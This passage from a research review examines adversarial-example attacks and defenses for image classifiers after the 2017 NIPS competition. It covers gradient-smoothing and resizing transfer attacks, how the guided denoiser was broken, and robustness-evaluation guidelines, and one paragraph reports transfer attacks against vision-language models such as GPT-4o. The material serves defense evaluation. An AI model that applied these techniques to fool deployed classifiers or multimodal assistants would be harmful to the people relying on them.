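In March 2018, Xie and colleagues built the resizing and padding of R&P into TSAIL's momentum attack. Only the gradient changes:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(T(x_t; p), y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(T(x_t; p), y) \rVert_1}$$

The operation $T$ randomly resizes and pads the image with probability $p$, and the attacker backpropagates through $T$ to get the gradient for the original pixels. A higher $p$ made the adversarial examples transfer better but fool the surrogate models less often.

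In a test with the competition's limits and TSAIL's eight surrogates, the attack fooled R&P and NIPS-r3 on about two thirds of 5,000 images. It fooled the guided denoiser on only 20.0%, compared with 14.9% for momentum alone and 22.7% for resizing without momentum. The denoiser, which had won the defense competition, still held up well, possibly because TSAIL had trained it on attacks against the same eight networks.

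The competition's official results show the same strength. TSAIL's winning attack succeeded against TSAIL's own defense 13.6% of the time, which was the attack's worst-case score, its lowest success rate against any defense in the final.

Xie and colleagues report that their improvement raised average success from 66.4% to 73.0%. Three of the six targets in that average were public networks that the attack had used as surrogates, and momentum alone fooled those more than 95% of the time. On the other three targets, which were competition entries, the average rose from 35.7% to 51.4%.

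### Smoothing the gradient

The guided denoiser gave way a year later. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, started from an attack on many shifted copies of the image at once:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J(T_{ij}(x'), y)$$

Here $T_{ij}$ shifts the image by $i$ pixels in one direction and $j$ in the other, and the weights $w_{ij}$ are smaller for larger shifts. With shifts of up to 7 pixels either way, this takes 15 × 15 = 225 gradients per step. To avoid the cost, they assumed that a small shift of the image hardly changes the network's gradient. Averaging over all the shifts then amounts to blurring a single gradient with the table of weights, $W$:

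$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, \nabla_x J(T_{ij}(x), y) \;\approx\; W * \nabla_x J(x, y)$$

The attack uses the blurred gradient wherever the original method used the plain one. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have gradients of +0.04, −0.01 and +0.03, and the blur gives the middle pixel a weight of ½ and each neighbour ¼. The middle gradient becomes 0.010 − 0.005 + 0.0075 = +0.0125, so the attack now increases that pixel's value along with its neighbours', which makes the perturbation smoother.

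Dong and colleagues tested the attack on the competition's 1,000 development images with ε = 16 and ten steps for the iterative attacks. The surrogates were four networks with ordinary training: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152. The table gives success rates:

| Attack | The baseline defense | HGD | R&P | NIPS-r3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 13.4% | 4.9% | 13.8% | 19.8% |
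| Momentum | 32.8% | 38.6% | 32.8% | 43.9% |
| Momentum, smoothed | 69.6% | 73.3% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Random resizing | 45.9% | 57.7% | 51.7% | 63.7% |
| Random resizing, smoothed | 78.0% | 82.6% | 81.4% | 83.1% |

The attacker had no copies of the defended networks and made no queries while generating the images. The attack takes ten steps on four networks, so it computes 40 gradients per photograph, half as many as TSAIL's winning attack. Blurring adds little computation. A team could probably have run this attack within the 2017 time limit. The participant toshi-k smoothed gradients in the competition, but used fewer surrogate networks.

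These error rates are not directly comparable with competition scores, because ε was always 16, while the competition's four limits averaged 10. This difference in ε probably accounts for much of the gap between momentum alone fooling HGD 38.6% of the time here and 14.9% in the earlier test, although the surrogates also differed.

The test also gave the attacker an advantage that the competition's rules did not. Dong and colleagues chose the size of the blur by measuring success against five of their eight target defenses, including all three competition entries, on the same images. Success levelled off at about 15 by 15 pixels, so the exact size mattered little, but a 2017 competitor would have had to guess how much smoothing to use against those defenses.

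They explain the improvement by arguing that defended networks rely on different parts of a photograph than ordinary ones do, so an attack should depend less on exact positions. Smooth changes may also survive denoising and resizing better, but that can't be the whole reason, since smoothing also doubled success on the baseline, which does not clean its input. The shortcut of blurring the gradient instead of shifting the image rests on an assumption that is only roughly right. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* that shifting the image worked better.

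### Later attacks on the same defenses

Sharma and colleagues reported that the trained attack network that had fooled HGD on every development image also fooled R&P on 99.9% of them at ε = 32. Both defenses contained networks that had served as surrogates.

Success rates at the usual limits kept rising. *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports an average of 94.8% over five defenses, including the competition's top three (HGD, R&P and NIPS-r3). *Improving Adversarial Transferability by Stable Diffusion* (2023) used only Inception v3 as a surrogate and averaged 47.9% on seven defenses, again including those three. The best earlier attack in its comparison averaged 29.8%.

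In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, an attack called OPS used one surrogate model and fooled HGD, the guided denoiser, on 98.1% of the images, compared with 17.9% for the momentum attack. OPS computes gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image. HGD therefore eventually failed in its original setting too, where attackers don't have access to its weights.

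The error rate of an adversarially trained network in the same benchmark rose much less, from 40.6% under the momentum attack to 60.9% under OPS. Much of the 40.6% may be ordinary mistakes, because the benchmark counts every wrong label as a successful attack and even weak attacks scored about as high. The strongest attack on this network fine-tuned the surrogate first and reached 70.8%. Adversarial training thus gave weaker but more durable protection than the denoiser.

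### How the development images became a standard test

Researchers continued to use the 1,000 development images after the competition. *GADT* (2024) describes the set as widely used for evaluating transferable attacks, and Wang and colleagues used it for their entire comparison of more than one hundred attacks.

The competition's images are convenient for testing attacks. Each photograph is 299 by 299 pixels and comes with a checked label and a target label for targeted attacks. Common ImageNet networks classify nearly all of the original images correctly, so attacks cause most of the errors on the altered versions. The set has only a thousand images, so a university group can process it even with slow methods, and researchers who use it can compare their results with those of earlier papers.

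Kurakin and colleagues kept the final photographs secret to guard against overfitting. Later researchers often lose that safeguard because they tune and test on the same 1,000 images, as happened with the size of the blur.

The small number of images also limits precision. If an attack succeeds on half of 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points. Comparing two attacks on the same images is more precise, but if their results differ on 100 images, the margin for the difference is still about two points. Some claimed improvements are smaller than that. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) reports gains of 1.0 to 4.3 points over the momentum attack on seven networks, but only 0.1 to 0.7 points when the same change is added to a stronger variant.

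The choice of photographs also affects how well attacks transfer. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, took 19,025 ImageNet validation images that seven networks all classified correctly. Transfer success differed by up to 12.5% between random samples of 1,000 of these images. About half of the images were fragile enough that plain noise or a change of contrast made at least one network mislabel them. They allowed pixel changes of up to 38 levels, more than twice the competition's largest limit, and did not test the competition's set. A fixed set prevents this variation between papers, but it could favour one kind of attack in every paper that uses it.

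Researchers have also kept using the competition's networks out of habit. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (2025) still tests on Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and a ResNet-101, plus the three networks with ensemble adversarial training that were public in 2017. An attack can do well on these networks and poorly on others. In the 2026 benchmark, smoothing raised the momentum attack's success rate against the purifier DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3%, but lowered it from 28.1% to 19.0% on Swin, an undefended transformer.

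### Claimed gains over momentum

Dozens of papers have proposed improvements to the momentum attack, and their authors usually chose which other attacks to compare against and which settings to use. Three groups have since re-run many of the attacks under the same conditions.

Li and colleagues implemented more than 30 methods and tested them on 5,000 ImageNet images at ε = 8. Two well-known successors to momentum look ahead along the accumulated direction before computing the next gradient, but this made a negligible difference. The three best combinations of techniques used momentum and its two successors, one in each, and reduced the target networks' average accuracy to 42.42%, 42.45% and 42.46%. Altering the image before computing each gradient mattered much more. Combining several alterations generally helped, although adding scaling or image mixing to the best combination weakened the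 attack slightly.

Unequal computation had distorted other comparisons. Many newer attacks average the gradient over several altered copies of the image at every step, while the papers proposing them let the older attacks use only one copy. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues gave all such attacks the same number of copies, and the 2018 resizing attack then beat every similar successor they tested. Smoothing did consistently worse than resizing in their evaluation, whereas smoothed momentum had beaten resizing in the 2019 results on HGD, R&P and NIPS-r3. The ranking therefore seems to depend on the surrogate and target models.

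Zhao and colleagues also found, by five different measures, that almost all the transfer attacks altered images more noticeably than projected gradient descent did under the same ε. That fits the earlier finding that larger perturbations transfer better.

Wang and colleagues used the same ε, step size and number of steps (ten) for nearly all of their non-targeted attacks. Of the 24 later attacks that modify the gradient step, three did worse than momentum's average of 38.3%, one tied and two beat it by less than two points. Two of those three build on plain iteration, so they may have improved on it and still done worse than momentum. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the original papers.

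The largest gains are far too big to be noise. MEF, the best attack in its group, averaged 77.5% by looking for regions where the loss stays high around the altered image. OPS, from the group of attacks that transform the image, averaged 91.2%. But the benchmark did not equalize computation, and extra gradients can raise the average considerably. The 2018 resizing attack averaged 49.6%, while a version that averages the gradient over several resized copies reached 68.1%. It is unclear how much of their lead MEF and OPS would keep if the momentum and resizing attacks had the same computing budget.

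Transfer attacks now target vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Wang and colleagues attribute transfer between such models partly to their training, which places images and matching captions close together in a shared numerical space. An attack that disrupts this match on a public model can also mislead another model. *SGHA-Attack* (2026), a targeted attack of this kind, cites a 2025 method whose title claims success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Such rates are harder to compare than those for image classifiers because someone has to decide when a written answer counts as wrong.

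## Why high competition scores did not survive adaptive attacks

The researchers who broke the guided denoiser and random resizing in 2018 had advantages over the competition's attackers. They knew how each defense worked, attacked one defense at a time and could spend more than five seconds on a photograph. They also reported the result of their strongest attack rather than an average over many attacks. The fall from 95% to 0% doesn't by itself show which of these differences mattered. Some experiments changed only one or two conditions, so they are better evidence of which ones mattered.

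### Attackers did not know the defenses

Uesato and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of an attacker's knowledge of the defense. When they attacked the same denoiser and classifier at ε = 2, accuracy was 75% under an attack that ignored the denoiser and 0% under one that included it.

They call the difference obscurity. Let $m$ be the defended model and $\ell$ a loss that is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The true adversarial risk $L$ is the error rate that a perfect attacker would cause, one who finds a damaging image within the perturbation limit whenever one exists. A real attack $f$ returns a single altered image $f(x)$ and causes an error rate $\hat{L}(f)$ that may be lower:

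$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(m(x'), y)\right] \qquad \hat{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(m(f(x)), y)\bigr]$$

$$\text{Obscurity}(f) = L - \hat{L}(f)$$

The attack that ignored the denoiser caused errors on 25% of the images. The end-to-end attack caused errors on all of them, so the true risk was 100%. The 75-point gap between these percentages is the denoiser's obscurity to the weaker attack. Researchers usually can't calculate the true risk, because failing to find an image that causes an error doesn't prove that none exists. In those cases, a stronger attack gives only a lower bound on obscurity.

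Uesato and colleagues made the same comparison for other methods:

| Method | Data and ε | Accuracy in a test like the developers' own | Accuracy under stronger attack | Obscurity, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2 | 75% | 0% | 75 points |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | 10% | 65 points |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | 36% | 1% | 35 points |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | 0% | 15 points |
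| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 | 47% | just under 47% | close to 0 |

In the first four rows, the weaker attack targeted a substitute for the defended model, either the undefended classifier or, for random resizing, a fixed set of patterns. Running such an attack for longer may not help, because even a perfect adversarial example for the substitute might not fool the real model. For the adversarially trained network, the first attack already used gradients computed with the network's own weights. A second attack, which used no gradients, left accuracy at 51% and succeeded on only 0.2% of images where the gradient attack had failed.

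Every attack in the competition targeted substitute models rather than the defenses themselves, so a defense could score well through obscurity alone. The denoiser was still easy to test properly, because projected gradient descent found nearly all of its errors. Uesato and colleagues call a model transparent if an efficient attack can do this.

The ban on queries may have protected defenses too. Uesato and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a model defended by JPEG compression to 0% by estimating gradients from its outputs. The two attacks that broke the denoiser used its gradients directly, so they don't show how well it would have resisted an attacker who could only send queries.

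The best-supported explanation for the gap is that the competition's attackers lacked knowledge of the defenses, but later attacks succeeded even without that knowledge. By 2019, transfer attacks fooled each of the top three defenses on more than 80% of images at ε = 16. The competition measured resistance to the transfer attacks that teams could build by October 2017.

### Attacks had to work on many defenses, quickly

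Kurakin and colleagues define the competition's setting as one in which the attacker must construct examples that fool most machine learning models. Breaking one particular defense earned little. TSAIL's non-targeted attack fooled TSAIL's own defense on 13.6% of the images. Raising that to 100% would have added

$$\frac{100 - 13.6}{105} = 0.82 \text{ percentage points}$$

to the attack's average score. The gain would have disappeared if the change had cost the attack an average of 0.83 points against the other 104 defenses. Still, 0.82 points was more than the margin between first and second place. A team that knew how to break the denoiser would have had a reason to do it, so this explanation depends partly on the secrecy of the defenses.

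A later experiment suggests that the ranking undervalued attacks that worked on strong defenses. In work on feature denoising, Xie ran the five best 2017 attacks on TSAIL's defense at ε = 32 and found it mainly vulnerable to iwiwi's and toshi-k's, which had placed fourth and fifth. This perturbation limit was twice the competition's largest, so the attacks might have compared differently against TSAIL's defense in 2017. Other scoring rules might have led teams to build more specialized attacks, but that is conjecture.

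The time limit explains less, at least for non-targeted attacks, because the smoothed transfer attack of 2019 would probably have fit within it. An end-to-end attack on TSAIL's full entry would have had to compute four gradients per step. Running it for the 100 steps that Uesato and colleagues allowed would probably have exceeded the limit, but it's unclear whether the attack would have needed that many. The limit mattered more in the targeted track.

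### The average hid the most damaging attacks

The denoiser's 95.3% was an average that counted every attack equally, and the many weak attacks explain only part of it. The defense still labelled 86.4% of the images correctly against TSAIL's own non-targeted attack, which won its track. If every attack had been that damaging, the average would have been about nine points lower. The score was distorted more by the small weight given to the most damaging attack, which reduced the defense's accuracy to 11.8% but counted as one result in 145.

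Goodfellow (2018), who had helped organize the competition, criticized reporting a long list of error rates as evidence of a strong defense. He wrote in *New CleverHans Feature* that attackers will choose the most effective attack, "not a random attack drawn from a long list of ...". The competition's average score measures a defense's expected performance against such a randomly drawn attack.

He also considered the worst single attack too lenient a test, because an attacker can choose a different attack for each image. Here are two attacks on the same defense:

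| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | right | wrong | right | right | 75% |
| Attack B | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
| Better attack for each image | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 25% |

The average score is 62.5%, and the competition's worst-case score is 50%. An attacker who picks the better attack for each image lowers the score to 25%.

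The per-image figure can never be higher than the competition's worst-case score. Let $c_{k,a}$ be 1 if the defense labels image $k$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. For any image, the lowest result over all attacks is no higher than the result under any particular attack. Averaging over the images preserves this, and since it holds for every attack, it also holds for the most damaging one:

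$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \min_{a} c_{k,a} \;\le\; \min_{a} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} c_{k,a}$$

The two sides are equal only if a single attack fools the defense on every image where any attack succeeds. In Goodfellow's extreme case, there are $n$ attacks and $n$ images, and each attack succeeds on a different image. The worst single attack then causes an error rate of only $1/n$, but an attacker who can choose which attack to use on each image fools the defense on all of them.

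For TSAIL's defense, the per-image score is between 0% and 11.8%. The most damaging attack left 592 images correctly labelled, which sets the upper limit. The other attacks caused 29,548 errors in total. These could include errors on all 592 images, which would make the score 0%, but the published totals don't show which images were mislabelled.

Xie's test at ε = 32 used per-image scoring on ImageNet validation images. TSAIL's defense scored 0.04% against the five attacks together and 13.4% after Xie removed the attacks by iwiwi and toshi-k. Combining attacks may have contributed little to the 0.04% score, since Sharma and colleagues had found that the trained attack network alone fooled this defense on every development image at the same ε. According to the guidelines discussed below, the result for the worst single attack is often close to the per-image figure in practice.

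Per-image scoring also assumes a stronger attacker than the competition did, because the attacker must be able to try several attacks on a model and keep the best result. Goodfellow suggested that attackers without this access could instead submit whichever version fools the most surrogate models. If a defense behaves randomly, an attacker would have to compare each version's average success over several runs.

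### Both sides used the same public networks

Attackers used the baseline's published weights to fit their images to that network alone. Publishing the weights therefore hurt the baseline but helped defenders who placed resizing or a filter in front of the same network.

It's less clear how much the denoiser gained. TSAIL had trained it mostly on attacks against eight public networks, but iwiwi trained its attack on six of the same eight and still did great damage at ε = 32. The iwiwi and toshi-k attacks differed from the others in how they changed images, and TSAIL's training images included neither kind of change.

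The denoiser's average may therefore have been high more because the attacks it faced resembled those it was trained on than because of the shared networks. Testing this would require retraining the denoiser with other attacks, or with other networks, and comparing the results. Until then, both versions of the explanation are conjecture for the denoiser, although the effect on the baseline is well established.

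### No one attacked the final defenses again

The competition ended before attackers could study the final defenses. The baseline had already fallen from first place to 56th after its weights became public, which showed how much such study could matter.

The final entries were never tested against adaptive attacks in the competition. The rules required teams to release their code, so the secrecy that had helped their scores ended with the competition. If the organizers had held another round a few months later, attackers could have run a standard gradient attack through the denoiser.

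The evidence for this explanation is strong, but most of it also supports the explanation that attackers lacked knowledge of the defenses. Because the competition stopped after the final round, attackers couldn't use what they could then learn about the defenses. That would have mattered much less for a defense that already resisted attackers with full knowledge of it.

### Is resistance to uninformed attackers useful?

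Liao and colleagues argued that defenses against black-box attacks are more desirable because white-box attacks are less likely in practical systems. They cite no data on how often real attackers have access to a model. The premise is plausible for a company that keeps its networks on its own servers, but it fits their system poorly because they used public classifiers and released the denoiser's code. Even without access to the model, attackers could defeat the denoiser with newer transfer attacks.

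Kurakin and colleagues concluded that practical applications may be able to achieve reasonable robustness against black-box attacks, though they acknowledged that worst-case accuracy was lower than the average. Later attacks undermined this conclusion for the top entries but did not rule out such robustness in general. In the test where TSAIL's defense scored 0.04%, an adversarially trained ResNet-152 correctly labelled 43.1% of the images. Xie had trained it with 30-step attacks and no denoising.

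*Adversarial Vision Challenge*, the proposal for the 2018 contest, presented the 2017 results as proof that ensemble adversarial training can effectively defend against transfer attacks. This overstated the results, since the baseline used this training and had a worst-case score of only 1.9%.

Athalye and Carlini replied to the denoiser's developers that security against oblivious attacks "is not useful". Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker in 2017 solely to show that some defenses failed against even an extremely weak opponent. Athalye and Carlini added that many earlier defenses were already secure against oblivious attacks and that, in their experience, defenses that fail white-box tests tend to fail black-box tests too.

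Their objection to the denoiser paper's use of the term "white-box" is convincing. But their experiment doesn't measure how well the denoiser protected against attackers without access, and the denoiser did give some protection for a time. The improved transfer attacks of 2019 confirmed their general observation.

Uesato and colleagues considered much of the reported progress against white-box attacks illusory, but credited ensemble adversarial training and the guided denoiser with real progress against black-box attacks, which they defined as those where the attacker has no access to the model and does not know which defense it uses. They attributed this progress largely to standardized tests such as the competition. Their view is the fairest reading of the 2017 results, provided that "progress" means resistance to the attacks of the time.

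The disagreement is mostly about whether a defender can expect to keep the design secret. A useful test would give the attacker the method but not the trained weights, so the attacker could build a similar defense and attack that. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran a test close to this one on newer purifiers in 2026 and found that keeping the purifier secret gave little protection.

### How guidelines and later contests responded

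Kurakin and Goodfellow later joined several of the critics in writing *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defenses. They argue that a defender can't reasonably expect to keep the algorithm secret, even from a black-box attacker. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, and they publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret.

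Defenders may keep a small secret if they can replace it easily and attackers can't extract it through queries. The random numbers that iyswim's defense draws for each image would qualify, unlike the fact that it resizes images. TSAIL's denoiser weights would be a poor secret because replacing them after a leak would mean training a new network.

The guidelines also say that there is no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. In them, Carlini and Wagner regret not making clear that they introduced this attacker only as a minimal test, and they discourage others from citing their paper to justify its use.

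Under one rule that favours the defenders, a successful attack counts as a break only if it stays within the limits that the defense claims. The white-box results therefore refute the "white-box" claims for the denoiser, but not its score against uninformed attackers. Under the guidelines, the objection to that score would be that it depends on the assumption that the design could stay secret.

The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge addressed many of the same problems through its rules:

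| Weakness in 2017 | 2019 guidelines | 2018 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers did not know the defense | Assume that they know all of it | Up to 1,000 queries per image, each returning only a label |
| Attacks had to work on many defenses within five seconds per image | Design attacks for the defense, and check that doubling the steps gains nothing | Attacks could adjust to each model, with 90 seconds per image |
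| The score was an average over attacks | Report the best attack for each image | Use the smallest successful change found by any of the five best attacks |
| Many attacks were alike | Use attacks that really differ, and include some that the defense did not train on | No specific rule |
| No one attacked the final defenses again | Release code and weights, and keep testing | Repeated rounds, then white-box tests of the three winners |

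*Adversarial Vision Challenge*, a paper by the organizers of the 2018 contest, says that defending against the generic attacks of 2017 is much simpler than resisting attacks made for a specific model. The 2018 contest let attacks query the defended model, so even in the final round, an attack program written in advance could adapt to a previously unseen defense.

Under these rules, all three winning teams used adversarial training with iterative attacks. *Guessing Smart* (2018), a paper on the attack that came second in the targeted track, notes that denoisers were "notably absent" among the winning models. The paper gives no reason, but the published breaks may have discouraged teams from using them.

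Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, who built this attack, also learned from the 2017 defenses. They observed that denoisers and random transformations tend to remove fine detail, much as a blur does. They therefore concentrated their random search on smooth patterns, which such defenses are less likely to remove, and needed far fewer queries.

The winning defenses were much more robust than the baselines under the contest's rules, but little of that improvement carried over when the organizers ran four gradient attacks with full access. Allowing queries therefore didn't make the contest equivalent to a white-box test. Its scores also aren't comparable with those of 2017, because it used 64-by-64-pixel images and measured changes by the L2 norm.

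CAAD 2018 kept the ban on queries but used per-image scoring. Xie's winning entry scored 50.6% and the runner-up 40.8%. All the other defenses scored below 10%, many of them below 1%. The perturbation limit had also doubled to 32, so stricter scoring wasn't the only reason for the low results.

Xie's entry shows that a defense can score well against black-box attacks and also hold up under a white-box attack. It kept 40.4% accuracy on ImageNet images under a 100-step attack on its own weights at ε = 16. That attack aimed at randomly chosen labels, and a non-targeted one might have lowered accuracy further. Still, 40.4% is far above the guided denoiser's 0%, and the main difference is that Xie trained the network on iterative attacks against itself.

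*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tested ImageNet models separately under white-box, transfer and query attacks, and plotted their accuracy against the size of the change to the image and the strength of the attack. The plots show where a defense fails, which a single average over attacks and size limits hides.

### Do researchers still rely on fixed attacks?

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of gradient masking, such as one-step attacks that beat iterative ones. They cautioned that the list might be incomplete, but researchers later began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defense was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network.

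The defense showed none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4, one version kept 60.6% accuracy under ten steps of projected gradient descent, compared with 50.9% for the same kind of network without noise. When Popovic and colleagues averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, its accuracy fell to 44.5%, more than six points below the network without noise. They recommend adding this kind of attack to the test, but warn that the test may still miss some cases.

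Fixed attacks remain the norm for benchmarks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses, as the de facto standard. It warns that testing at a single perturbation limit can make a failed attack look like real robustness. Newer tools tune AutoAttack's settings automatically or divide the available steps among several attacks, but they still adapt less than an attack designed for a particular defense.

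Several recent papers on diffusion purifiers include adaptive tests. The main doubt about these tests is whether the attacks are strong enough, especially when they only approximate the purifier's gradient. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that nearly all new defenses underwent adaptive testing by 2020, but their estimate does not cover 2025 or 2026, so it is uncertain how common such testing is today.
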